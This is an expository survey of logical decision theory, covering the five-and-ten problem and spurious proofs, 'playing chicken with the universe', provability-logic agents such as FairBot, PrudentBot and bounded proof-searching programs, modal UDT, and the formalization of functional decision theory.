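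This argument is about the lengths of proofs, and Slepnev didn't prove that any particular agent would fail. Orthonormal asked whether someone could design a world in which an agent that goes through proofs from shortest to longest is certain to find a chosen spurious proof first, and Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter, gRR, proposed several such worlds but had trouble proving that they worked. Slepnev objected that Löb's theorem didn't obviously apply to one of them, because the agent might find a different proof earlier and stop there. The marked lines of the derivation raise the same difficulty, since proving that the agent fails requires facts about its search order, as does proving that it succeeds.

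### How the search order determines the action

Benson-Tilsen made the problem manageable by giving the agent a simple search order that it knows. The agent's actions are numbered, and each has an ordered list of possible payoffs. For each action in turn, the agent goes down the list and asks an oracle, which is always correct, whether PA can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It records the first payoff that gets a yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, or the highest-numbered of these if several tie. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA can prove each action's true payoff.

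For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. Suppose it asks about a false payoff and gets a yes. PA also proves the true payoff, and an action can't have two payoffs, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take that action. PA then proves every statement about what the action pays, including the one for the first payoff on the list. The agent asks about that payoff first, so it records that one.

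The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs, the first payoff on each list and the tie rule. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, an agent with two actions takes the worse one if and only if that action's true payoff and the first payoff on its list both beat the first payoff on the better action's list. A tie in either comparison goes to the higher-numbered action. The table applies this condition to the two bills.

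| First payoff tried for the $5 bill | First payoff tried for the $10 bill | Choice if the $10 bill has the higher number | Choice if the $10 bill has the lower number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 | $5 |
| 5 | 0 | $5 | $5 |
| 5 | 5 | $10 | $5 |
| Any | 10 | $10 | $10 |

The top row is the most worrying, because a programmer looping over possible payoffs will probably start at 0 and count up. Let action 1 be taking the $10 bill and action 2 be taking the $5 bill. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. Then PA also proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, and the agent records 0 for action 1 because it checks 0 first. For action 2 it records either 0 or 5. Action 2 is at least as good in both cases and wins ties, so the agent takes it. Therefore, if PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this,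 and the agent takes the $5.

If the bills swap numbers, the same argument rules out action 1 again. Action 1 is now the $5 bill, so the agent correctly takes the $10 bill, but only after recording that the $5 bill pays nothing. When every list starts at 0 and no payoff is negative, this agent always takes the highest-numbered action. With a hundred actions, it would take the last one even if that paid $1 and each of the others paid $1,000,000.

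When every list starts at 10, the agent always takes the $10 bill. If it took the $5 bill, it must have recorded that bill's true payoff, 5, because PA is sound. For the $10 bill, it must have recorded either the true payoff or the first on the list, and both are 10. But then it would have taken the $10 bill, a contradiction. The agent may still record a false payoff for the $5 bill. If the $10 bill has the higher number, the agent records 10 for both bills, and the tie rule makes it take the $10 bill.

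With more than two actions, the agent chooses the one that wins this test against every other. Benson-Tilsen shows that there is always exactly one. Anyone who knows the true payoffs and the start of each list can find it without a proof search, by going through the actions once and testing each against the winner so far.

An instruction to find a payoff for each action and take the best one doesn't specify where the lists start. That starting point is an undeclared parameter, and it can determine which bill the agent takes.

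### Playing chicken

Nesov had found a remedy before Benson-Tilsen proved his theorem. In December 2011 he recalled working it out explicitly that April on the private mailing list. In this remedy, before the agent looks for any payoffs, it checks whether the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once. The community named this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

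The agent never has to carry out the rule, although it looks self-destructive. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, there is no such proof, and therefore no spurious proof that starts from it.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on Nesov's idea and his own, describes the full agent in three steps. The agent has an oracle that determines what the formal system can prove.

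1. If the system proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. For every action, find some payoff that the system proves would follow from it. If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff from step 2.

Slepnev showed that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The system can still prove the ordinary payoffs from the world's code. If it also proved that one box paid $42, it would have two payoffs for the same action and could conclude that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so the system would be unsound. Each action therefore has only one provable payoff. Step 2 uses "some" payoff without specifying a search order, but programmers who choose different orders here will find the same payoffs.

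Step 3 contains a smaller unstated assumption. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) points out that the agent must always be able to determine which of two payoffs is larger. The agent can do this easily for whole numbers and fractions, but the algorithm doesn't work if payoffs can be any real number.

The oracle is imaginary, so Nesov also described a version that could run on a real computer. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), he supposes that the ordinary proofs have length at most L. If a spurious proof of similar length gave a different payoff for the same action, the two could be combined into a proof, a little over 2L long, that the agent doesn't take that action. So the agent first searches all proofs up to that length for predictions of its own action, and does the opposite of any it finds. The agent then can't find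 a spurious payoff before it decides.

This version again requires someone to choose a constant, because the programmer must know L. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that a longer check changes the agent's code, which may lengthen the proofs about the agent and so raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though not in his example, and said he needed an upper bound on L that held even with the longer check.

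### Why the agent has few alternatives

Starting every list at the highest possible payoff has the same effect as playing chicken. In Benson-Tilsen's cleaner version, each list begins with an imaginary payoff of infinity. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that the action had a payoff of infinity. The agent would then take an action whose recorded payoff was infinity, and PA would have proved a false payoff for the action the agent took. So a sound system never proves that the agent won't take some action. Later designs such as modal UDT also start from the best payoff and work down, so they don't need a separate chicken step.

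Benson-Tilsen argued that the only fix for this class of agents is to start every list at or above every possible payoff. Suppose the programmer knows which actions and payoffs are possible, but not which action pays what. Take the action whose list starts lowest, and suppose that some possible payoff is higher than that starting value. Another action, whose list starts no lower, might have that payoff. If it does, then by the theorem the agent will never take the first action, however much the first action pays.

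He assumes that the first action could always yield a higher payoff. If there is a highest payoff, he has overlooked a harmless exception. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the list for action 1 starts at 10 while the list for action 2 starts at 5. Applying the test above to every combination of payoffs shows that this agent always gets the best payoff available. Action 1 could beat action 2's starting value only by yielding 10, and then the agent loses nothing by taking it. With two actions and these payoffs, the programmer can therefore start one list a step lower, but only for the action that wins ties.

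The result covers agents that record one provable payoff per action, in worlds where PA can prove every payoff. It doesn't cover Slepnev's 2010 agent, which compares everything it has proved before it decides. But that agent also depends on the idea behind playing chicken. If it proved that it wouldn't take an action, and had enough room left in its search, it would go on to prove an enormous payoff for that action and then take the action.

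### What playing chicken costs

Benson-Tilsen didn't much like his own conclusion. An agent that plays chicken protects itself by making sure it can't work out what it will do, and he thought this looked like deliberate sabotage of its self-knowledge. People often know what they are about to choose, apparently without harm. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* imagines an agent that pictures the number on a bill only when it is about to take that bill. Anyone with a scan of its brain could show which bill it was going to take. If the agent treated such a scan like a proof, it would have to take the other bill.

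He also left open whether an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. Deleting the chicken step would bring back the spurious proofs, even though anyone who trusts PA can see from outside that the agent never uses it. The agent itself can't prove in PA that the step is never used, because that would mean proving that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem has also caused trouble for work on self-modification more generally, where logical agents had to prove that their actions would meet some standard. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead consider agents that maximise expected utility, and sketch conditions under which several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time.

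Moving from proofs to probabilities doesn't remove the original problem, because an agent can't condition on an action that has probability zero. The obvious counterpart of playing chicken is to take any such action at once. Benson-Tilsen warned that, in the framework he had in mind for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. He took his theorem as a small piece of evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents who don't know all those consequences.

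A real machine can never be quite sure what its hardware will do, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that such uncertainty often doesn't prevent the problem. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within that 95%. Uncertainty can also let the agent compare its options but make the comparison absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects the right path to go badly, because it assumes its circuits would be damaged, and it may keep going left for that reason alone.

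Slepnev found a different difficulty with deliberately adding randomness. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's code runs once to make the choice and once inside the prediction. If both runs share the same random event, the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to find out for itself. If each run has its own, conditioning on the agent's action gives no information about the prediction, and the agent still faces the original logical question.

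The agent can also make itself try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. One way is a softer form of playing chicken, in which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn how well each action turns out. But it learns what happens when it acts unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it acts that way as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a single unpredictable theft, so the agent may learn that stealing is worthwhile. If it then stole as a rule, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

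## What else must be fixed before a proof-based agent chooses well?

An agent that never acts on a spurious proof can still choose badly, because it can use only what it manages to prove. Its choice depends on its axioms, how far it searches, and what it does when the search finds nothing. Provability logic, a formal language for statements about what PA proves, let researchers compare agents that differ in these ways by calculating what each would do, without running a search that might never end.

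### How an agent and a problem become formulas

Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), adds the box to propositional logic, where □S stands for "PA proves S". The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence of arithmetic with that form. Anyone can therefore establish facts about GL by reasoning informally about PA. A computer can also decide whether GL proves a given formula, although this may take a very long time for long formulas.

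An agent that reasons about its own choice has a circular definition, and circular definitions don't always work. "p is true if and only if p is false" has no solution, and "p is true if and only if p is true" has two. But if every p on the right-hand side is inside a box, there is always a solution that doesn't mention p, and PA can prove any two solutions equivalent. For example, the solution of p ↔ □p is "true", by Löb's theorem. If p is instead true exactly when PA doesn't prove it (p ↔ ¬□p), the solution is ¬□⊥.

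*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to use this for a simple agent. The world pays 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, the payoff is 10", and otherwise takes action 2. Let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the payoff is 10". The two programs then become two formulas:

- u ↔ a
- a ↔ □(a → u)

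Substituting the first into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a for any a, so a is true. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

Only the agent's formula needs a box. The world program runs the agent, so its formula can mention *a* directly. If the agent also ran the world program, the two would call each other forever, so the agent has to prove things about the world instead. Because the agent's formula refers to the world only inside a box, the two formulas together have exactly one solution, and programmers who agree on the formulas must also agree on what the agent does.

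### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues used this method to study the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. For two FairBots, each of which cooperates if PA proves that the other will, the formulas are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. The proof that they cooperate uses Löb's theorem and does not assume that the two programs are identical. FairBots therefore still cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, or when they search for proofs in different formal systems that have enough in common. An older design, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of its own code.

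FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it would do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects

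PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

The second proof has to be in a stronger system for PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including this false one, so showing that no such proof exists also shows that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. A PrudentBot that used PA for both proofs would defect against FairBot and, for a similar reason, against itself.

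A programmer who knew only the idea "cooperate with those who cooperate with you but not with DefectBot" could easily use PA for both proofs and lose the cooperation that PrudentBot was meant to preserve. Barasz and colleagues do state which system each proof needs, so the choice isn't an undeclared parameter of their proposal. They add that a system much stronger than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

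They also show why PrudentBot's formula has to refer to a third program. Suppose an agent's choice depends only on what PA proves about how the opponent treats it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's formula therefore gives the same result for FairBot and CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with CooperateBot too.

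### What happens when the search has a limit

These agents can't run on a real computer, because a search through all proofs never ends if there is nothing to find. Barasz and colleagues said that readers could build versions with bounded searches, and that all the paper's theorems would hold for them with the right parameters. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough for bounded versions of all these agents, and listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem.

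*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) had already supplied the mathematics for FairBot. Its version of FairBot checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates. Two such programs cooperate with each other when k is large enough. It may seem that both searches should run out without finding a proof, so that both programs defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and none of them got it right at first without a hint.

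His theorem puts a length limit on the box, so □ₖS means that S has a proof of at most k characters. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit that grows with k. Suppose the formal system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself", and f(k) is k.

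The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough to leave room for the argument, and the required rate depends on the notation. The argument has to include k, which takes about log k characters in binary but about k in the traditional notation of PA, where 5 is written as SSSSS0. With that notation, a search limit of k would be too small for the theorem to apply. The argument also has to state, inside one proof, that another proof exists, so Critch needs a bound on how much longer a proof becomes when the system encodes it. He expects practical proof checkers to need only a fixed multiple of the original length, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

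Critch's theorem requires that f grow this fast, but his proof uses that fact inside the formal system, so the system must also be able to prove it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls this condition "internal domination". He asks mathematicians to establish it for a specific system and then use a "repaired" cooperation argument to calculate the threshold. Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so a programmer has to guess a limit, and a FairBot whose limit is too small defects even against CooperateBot.

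A fixed limit causes another problem when the opponent's program is long, because a proof about the opponent has to refer to its code. Critch therefore also considers agents whose limit increases with the length of the opponent's code. He shows that two such agents cooperate, even if their programs and basic limits differ, as long as both basic limits are large enough and the limits increase fast enough.

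In 2022, Critch and his co-authors compared two programs, DUPOC and CUPOD. DUPOC, a new name for FairBot with a search limit, defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. When the limit is large, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems nicer because it cooperates by default. The bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to both pairs, so each program finds the proof it is looking for and acts on it. When about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked to predict what two DUPOCs would do, about 95% guessed that they would find no proof and defect.

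The proof-length limit can reverse CUPOD's behaviour even against DefectBot. A limit of 10 characters is too short for a proof that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD cooperates and DefectBot exploits it. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

A third program, CIMCIC, looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate if their limits are large enough, though they might seem likely to wait for each other forever. A CIMCIC also cooperates with a DUPOC. The order in which any of these programs checks proofs doesn't affect the result, because each looks for a proof of a single statement, whereas the agents in the five-and-ten problem compared the first payoffs they found.

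The match between DUPOC and CUPOD was harder. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but couldn't prove it. The programs look the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, but the proof checker inside them doesn't swap the two. Settling the match requires showing that one program's search fails and that the other program can't prove this failure within its own limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues resolved the problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), after specifying a concrete proof system for the programs to use. They also applied related techniques to other questions on the 2022 list.

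Other recent work relaxes the assumptions behind these games. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have only a belief about which program they face. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs with access to more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. Levine describes agents that run the opponent's code instead of looking for proofs about it. With a small probability they act without running it, so two of them don't simulate each other forever. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in games where the players submit programs.

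### Modal UDT and its settings

In 2014, Slepnev rewrote his version of UDT with a halting oracle in provability logic. The result, modal UDT, has a list of possible outcomes, a list of actions and a formal system in which to look for proofs. It chooses as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome. Go through the actions in order and ask, for each one, whether the formal system proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". Take the first action for which it does.
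2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next-best outcome, and continue down to the worst.
3. If the system proves nothing of this kind, take a default action, such as the first on the list.

Whoever builds this agent must therefore choose a formal system, an order for the outcomes, an order for the actions and a default. The order of outcomes has the most obvious effect. Suppose the agent started from the worst outcome in the five-and-ten problem, where the only payoffs are $5 and $10. It would prove that taking the $5 bill gives the worst outcome, and then take that bill.

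The order of actions can decide how much the agent gets, not just how it breaks ties. Suppose that going left yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and that going right yields the reverse. PA is consistent, so the agent should go left. Suppose also that the agent searches for proofs in PA, with left first on its list. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the first statement the agent asks about, and the agent would go left. So if the agent goes right, PA is consistent and going right yields 0. PA can prove this.

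The agent cannot prove that either direction pays 10. If PA proved that going left pays 10, it could also prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent PA would make the agent go left and get 0. A consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA proved that going right pays 10, or that going left pays 0, the agent would act on the proof and get a different payoff, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent can therefore prove only that going right pays 0, so it goes right.

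If right comes first on the list, the argument reverses. An inconsistent PA would now make the agent go right, so PA proves that if the agent goes left, PA is consistent and the payoff is 10. The agent goes left and gets 10. Two programmers who thought of the order as a way to break ties could build agents that get different payoffs, 10 and 0, though the two actions never tie. An agent that searches in PA+1 goes left with either order, because PA+1 includes the consistency of PA as an axiom.

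### Taking second best when the best is available

Fallenstein found a problem in which modal UDT does badly for a subtler reason. There are two actions and three outcomes. The safe action always gives the middle outcome. The bold action gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take the bold action, in which case it gives the worst.

An agent that always takes the bold action gets the best outcome, because a sound system can't prove that the agent does anything else. But modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA, takes the safe action. The following argument, which PA can carry out, shows why.

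1. PA proves that the safe action gives the middle outcome, so the agent never searches below the middle outcome.
2. The agent therefore takes the bold action only if PA proves that it gives the best or the middle outcome.
3. Suppose PA also has a proof that the bold action gives the worst outcome. An action can't have two outcomes, so if the agent takes the bold action, PA proves that it doesn't.
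4. By the rules of the problem, the bold action then gives the worst outcome. So if PA has a proof that the bold action gives the worst outcome, it does give the worst outcome.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the bold action gives the worst outcome.

If the agent took the bold action anyway, it would be acting on a proof of a better outcome. PA would then have proved two different outcomes for the bold action, and would therefore also prove that the agent doesn't take it. A sound system can't prove that if the agent takes the bold action. So the agent takes the safe action.

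The statement "if I take the bold action, I get the worst outcome" is true only because the agent doesn't take the bold action. Starting from the best outcome still prevents PA from proving that the agent avoids the bold action. But in every situation consistent with PA where the agent takes it, PA "proves" that it won't. The protection against spurious proofs has therefore distorted the agent's idea of what would happen if it took the bold action.

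A stronger formal system can help, but only with the right order of actions.

| Formal system | First action on the list | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Bold | Safe | Middle |
| PA | Safe | Safe | Middle |
| PA+1 | Bold | Bold | Best |
| PA+1 | Safe | Safe | Middle |

In the third row, if PA+1 were inconsistent, it would prove the first statement the agent asks about, and the agent would take the bold action. So if PA proved that the agent avoids the bold action, PA would also prove that PA+1 is consistent, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, this could happen only if PA were inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out. PA+1 therefore proves that the bold action gives the best outcome, and the agent takes it. If the safe action comes first, an inconsistent system would make the agent take the safe action, so this argument fails. The agent then gets only the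 middle outcome, even in PA+2 or PA+100.

### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

Fallenstein had also proved, in November 2014, that modal UDT does as well as any agent could if the problem is provably fair and the agent's formal system is strong enough. A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does, and provably fair if GL proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. For every provably fair problem that GL can express, there is a number n such that PA+n is strong enough for modal UDT to get the best available outcome when it searches for proofs in that system.

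The proof uses the fact that each action in a fair problem has one true outcome. Suppose the programmer adds a list of these outcomes to PA as an axiom. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to a better outcome, because it would then take that action and, since its axioms are true, get an outcome better than the best available, which is impossible. So it takes an action that gives the best outcome.

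Such an axiom would give the agent the answer, but Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a consistency axiom can replace it. For any GL formula without variables, some PA+n can prove or refute it, so a large enough n lets the agent work out the true outcomes. The order of actions then only breaks ties between equally good actions.

The number n has to depend on the problem, because every decision theory fails on some fair problem. For any theory, we can construct a problem that calculates what the theory would choose in it, then gives the second-best outcome to agents that make that choice and the best outcome to agents that choose differently. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's choice, but the theory always gets second best. Modal UDT with a strong enough system can prove what modal UDT with a weaker system would choose, and then choose differently,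 but it fails on a new problem built around its own choice. One could fairly reply that the winner has only done more calculation than the loser, and that this doesn't make it wiser.

No single formal system is therefore strong enough for every problem. A programmer who follows the idea behind modal UDT and picks PA, the obvious choice, gets an agent that can lose on fair problems that an agent using PA+1 would win.

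Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff showed why the problem also has to be fair. Suppose the agent can press a button or not. In one game it wins if PA proves that it presses the button, and in another it wins if PA proves that it doesn't. Neither game is fair, because an agent might press the button for reasons that PA can't verify. A program that always presses wins the first game, and one that never presses wins the second, but no agent that GL can describe in this way wins both.

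If PA were inconsistent, every box in the agent's formula would be true, whatever the game, and the agent would do the same thing in both games. So if the agent presses in the first game and doesn't in the second, PA must be consistent. The agent can win both prizes only if PA proves that the agent acts this way, but then PA would have proved its own consistency. Giving the agent a stronger formal system makes no difference, because the prizes depend on what PA proves.

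The problem with the bold and safe actions shows that a problem's fairness must also be provable. If PA is sound, this problem is fair. PA then never proves that an agent avoids the bold action when the agent takes it, so every agent that takes it gets the best outcome. But PA can't prove that the problem is fair, so the optimality result doesn't apply.

### Do short proofs pick out the real consequences of an action?

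A stronger system helps the agent but doesn't explain which provable statements describe what an action would really bring about. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length might distinguish these statements from the rest. He suggested that if PA has a short proof that A implies B, and every proof that A implies not-B is much longer, then B is what would really happen if A were true. This fits ordinary cases, where the proof of an action's payoff just follows the world program.

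In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Sam Eisenstat describes a world where this goes wrong. Action 1 gives the agent 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 gives it 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, the payoff is 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

PA is consistent, so intuitively the payoff for action 1 would be 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0. Eisenstat's argument, slightly simplified, has four steps.

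1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so the agent takes action 1.
2. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA has proved that action 1 pays 10, and therefore that if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent.
3. Together with step 1, this gives PA a proof of its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1, and PA would then be consistent after all.
4. A system like PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

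PA doesn't prove that the payoff of action 1 is something other than 0. If it did, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take action 1 and therefore, by step 1, prove its own consistency. So on a version of the conjecture that depends only on which statements PA can prove, the real payoff of action 1 is 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

For the version about length, Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of at most n characters. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent's whole search and confirming that it takes action 2, since anything follows from the false supposition that it takes action 1. But every such proof is longer than n characters, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proofs of the right payoff are therefore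 much longer than the proof of the wrong one.

This world is provably fair, so a stronger system does correct the agent's choice. If the agent searches in PA+1, it proves that action 1 yields 10 and takes it. But the conjecture was meant to explain what would follow from an action, and the short proof in PA still gives an answer that almost nobody would accept.

Eisenstat traced the error to step 2, which reasons backwards from the agent's action to the success of its search. The search causes the action, so supposing a different action shouldn't change what PA can prove. Causal decision theory avoids this mistake by cutting the links from an action to its causes before working out the effects. Eisenstat concluded that nobody yet had a good equivalent of this cut for logical facts.

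## Does functional decision theory say what to do in Newcomb's problem?

Eisenstat wanted a way to suppose that an agent acts differently without changing the facts that led to its action. Functional decision theory (FDT) also needs this, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask the modeller to supply it as a graph. With their graph for Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent takes one box. Anyone given only a description of the problem has to draw the graph first, and most of the dispute about FDT is over whether there is a right way to draw it.

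### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define the agent's choice as follows, where F is shorthand for a variable they write out in full:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

- P is a probability distribution over the variables in the agent's model of the world.
- G is a graph whose arrows show which variables change when another one does.
- x is what the agent has observed.
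- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- F is the variable for the output of this same formula, given this P, this G and this x.
- do(F = a) sets F to a, recomputes everything that the arrows reach from F, and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

The model therefore has to contain a name for a calculation that takes the model as its input. This circularity is harmless because a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself. The agent only needs a variable for the calculation's output and doesn't have to know its value in advance.

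In Newcomb's problem, F determines both the agent's act and the prediction, and the prediction determines whether the opaque box is full. Another variable makes the prediction wrong 1% of the time. Setting F to "one box" therefore gives a 99% chance of a full box, and setting it to "both boxes" gives a 1% chance. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in EDT, which conditions on the act.

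FDT also uses an observation to determine which variable the agent sets, whereas CDT conditions on the observation. When both boxes are transparent, the model has one variable for the agent's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. Let q be the probability that the agent takes both boxes on seeing an empty one. Setting the "full" variable to "one box" is worth $990,000 + $10q, and setting it to "both boxes" is worth $10,010 + $990q, so an agent that sees a full box takes only that box. If a programmer also conditioned on the full box out of habit, the agent would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both.

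The formula compares actions, which caused the trouble in Dai's game with two copies and two letters. The copies have different numbers, so they have different observations and different variables. If no arrow joins those variables, each copy treats the other's answer as having whatever probability P gives it. If P gives each letter an even chance, the two letters tie, as in UDT1. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version chooses among policies, and that this matters in some problems with several agents but in none of the paper's examples. A programmer who implemented the formula without the footnote would build an agent that chooses among actions, as UDT1 does.

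### Where the arrows come from

The smoking lesion problem shows how much depends on G. The probabilities for Newcomb's problem also fit the lesion problem if we rename "one-boxer" to "no lesion", a full box to survival, and so on. The EDT and CDT models of Newcomb's problem each work for the lesion problem too, but Yudkowsky and Soares have to draw a new graph, with no arrow from the decision function to the cancer. Their Newcomb graph does link the decision function to the prediction.

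Yudkowsky and Soares justify treating a predictor differently from a lesion by saying that a predictor reasons about the agent and a lesion doesn't. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. For example, two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they have different designs and are on opposite sides of the globe. But Yudkowsky and Soares give no test for whether two systems compute the same function. Their predictor doesn't strictly meet the definition, because she has only an accurate mental picture of the agent's decision function and doesn't run it.

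Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows how to define an operation that revises P on the supposition that any given logical sentence is true. They would have preferred to use one, but take G as an input instead. Judea Pearl, whose causal graphs they borrow, worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. They also say that nobody has done this for logical arrows, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate them.

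They also considered avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. The agent would have to imagine the predictor making her prediction as if the actual function behaved like the different one, which is the supposition it was trying to avoid.

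Yudkowsky and Soares call the remaining difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that may be impossible. The comparison is limited because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. According to the paper, a clever FDT agent is nearly certain that it will take one box, yet it still has to work out what would follow if its function returned "both boxes".

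Yudkowsky and Soares say less about how finely to divide decision functions. F depends on P, G and x, so on a strict reading any difference in beliefs or observations gives a different variable. They follow the strict reading in the lesion problem, where the agent doesn't know whether it likes smoking. They give separate variables to the version that likes smoking and the version that slightly dislikes it, and they hold the second at a fixed probability when they change the first. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, they treat both prisoners as computing one function, although the prisoners are in separate rooms and presumably see different things. Both choices are sensible, but a programmer with a new problem would have to guess which example to follow.

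### Two attempts to make counterpossibles precise

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, had already looked for a precise method. In their main example, two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

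Soares and Fallenstein's graphical method gives the shared algorithm its own node, with an arrow to each agent's action. Setting the node to "cooperate" yields a payoff of 2 and setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the agent cooperates. But whoever draws this graph has to recognise that both agents run the same algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could do so if its opponent's program were written in an unfamiliar programming language, or if someone had disguised it.

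Finding every exact copy of the agent's algorithm still wouldn't be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the model has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to this opponent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If the modeller draws arrows only to exact copies, this arrow is missing and defecting comes out ahead by 1. A change to the agent's algorithm should also affect a program that calls its code, but they had no rule for how far the change should spread to programs that merely correlate with the agent or rely on a rough model of it.

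Their other method replaces the graph with a search for proofs of what each output would lead to, much like modal UDT. This has an advantage over the graph: nobody has to mark the copies in advance, because a disguised copy can be proved to be one from the two programs themselves.

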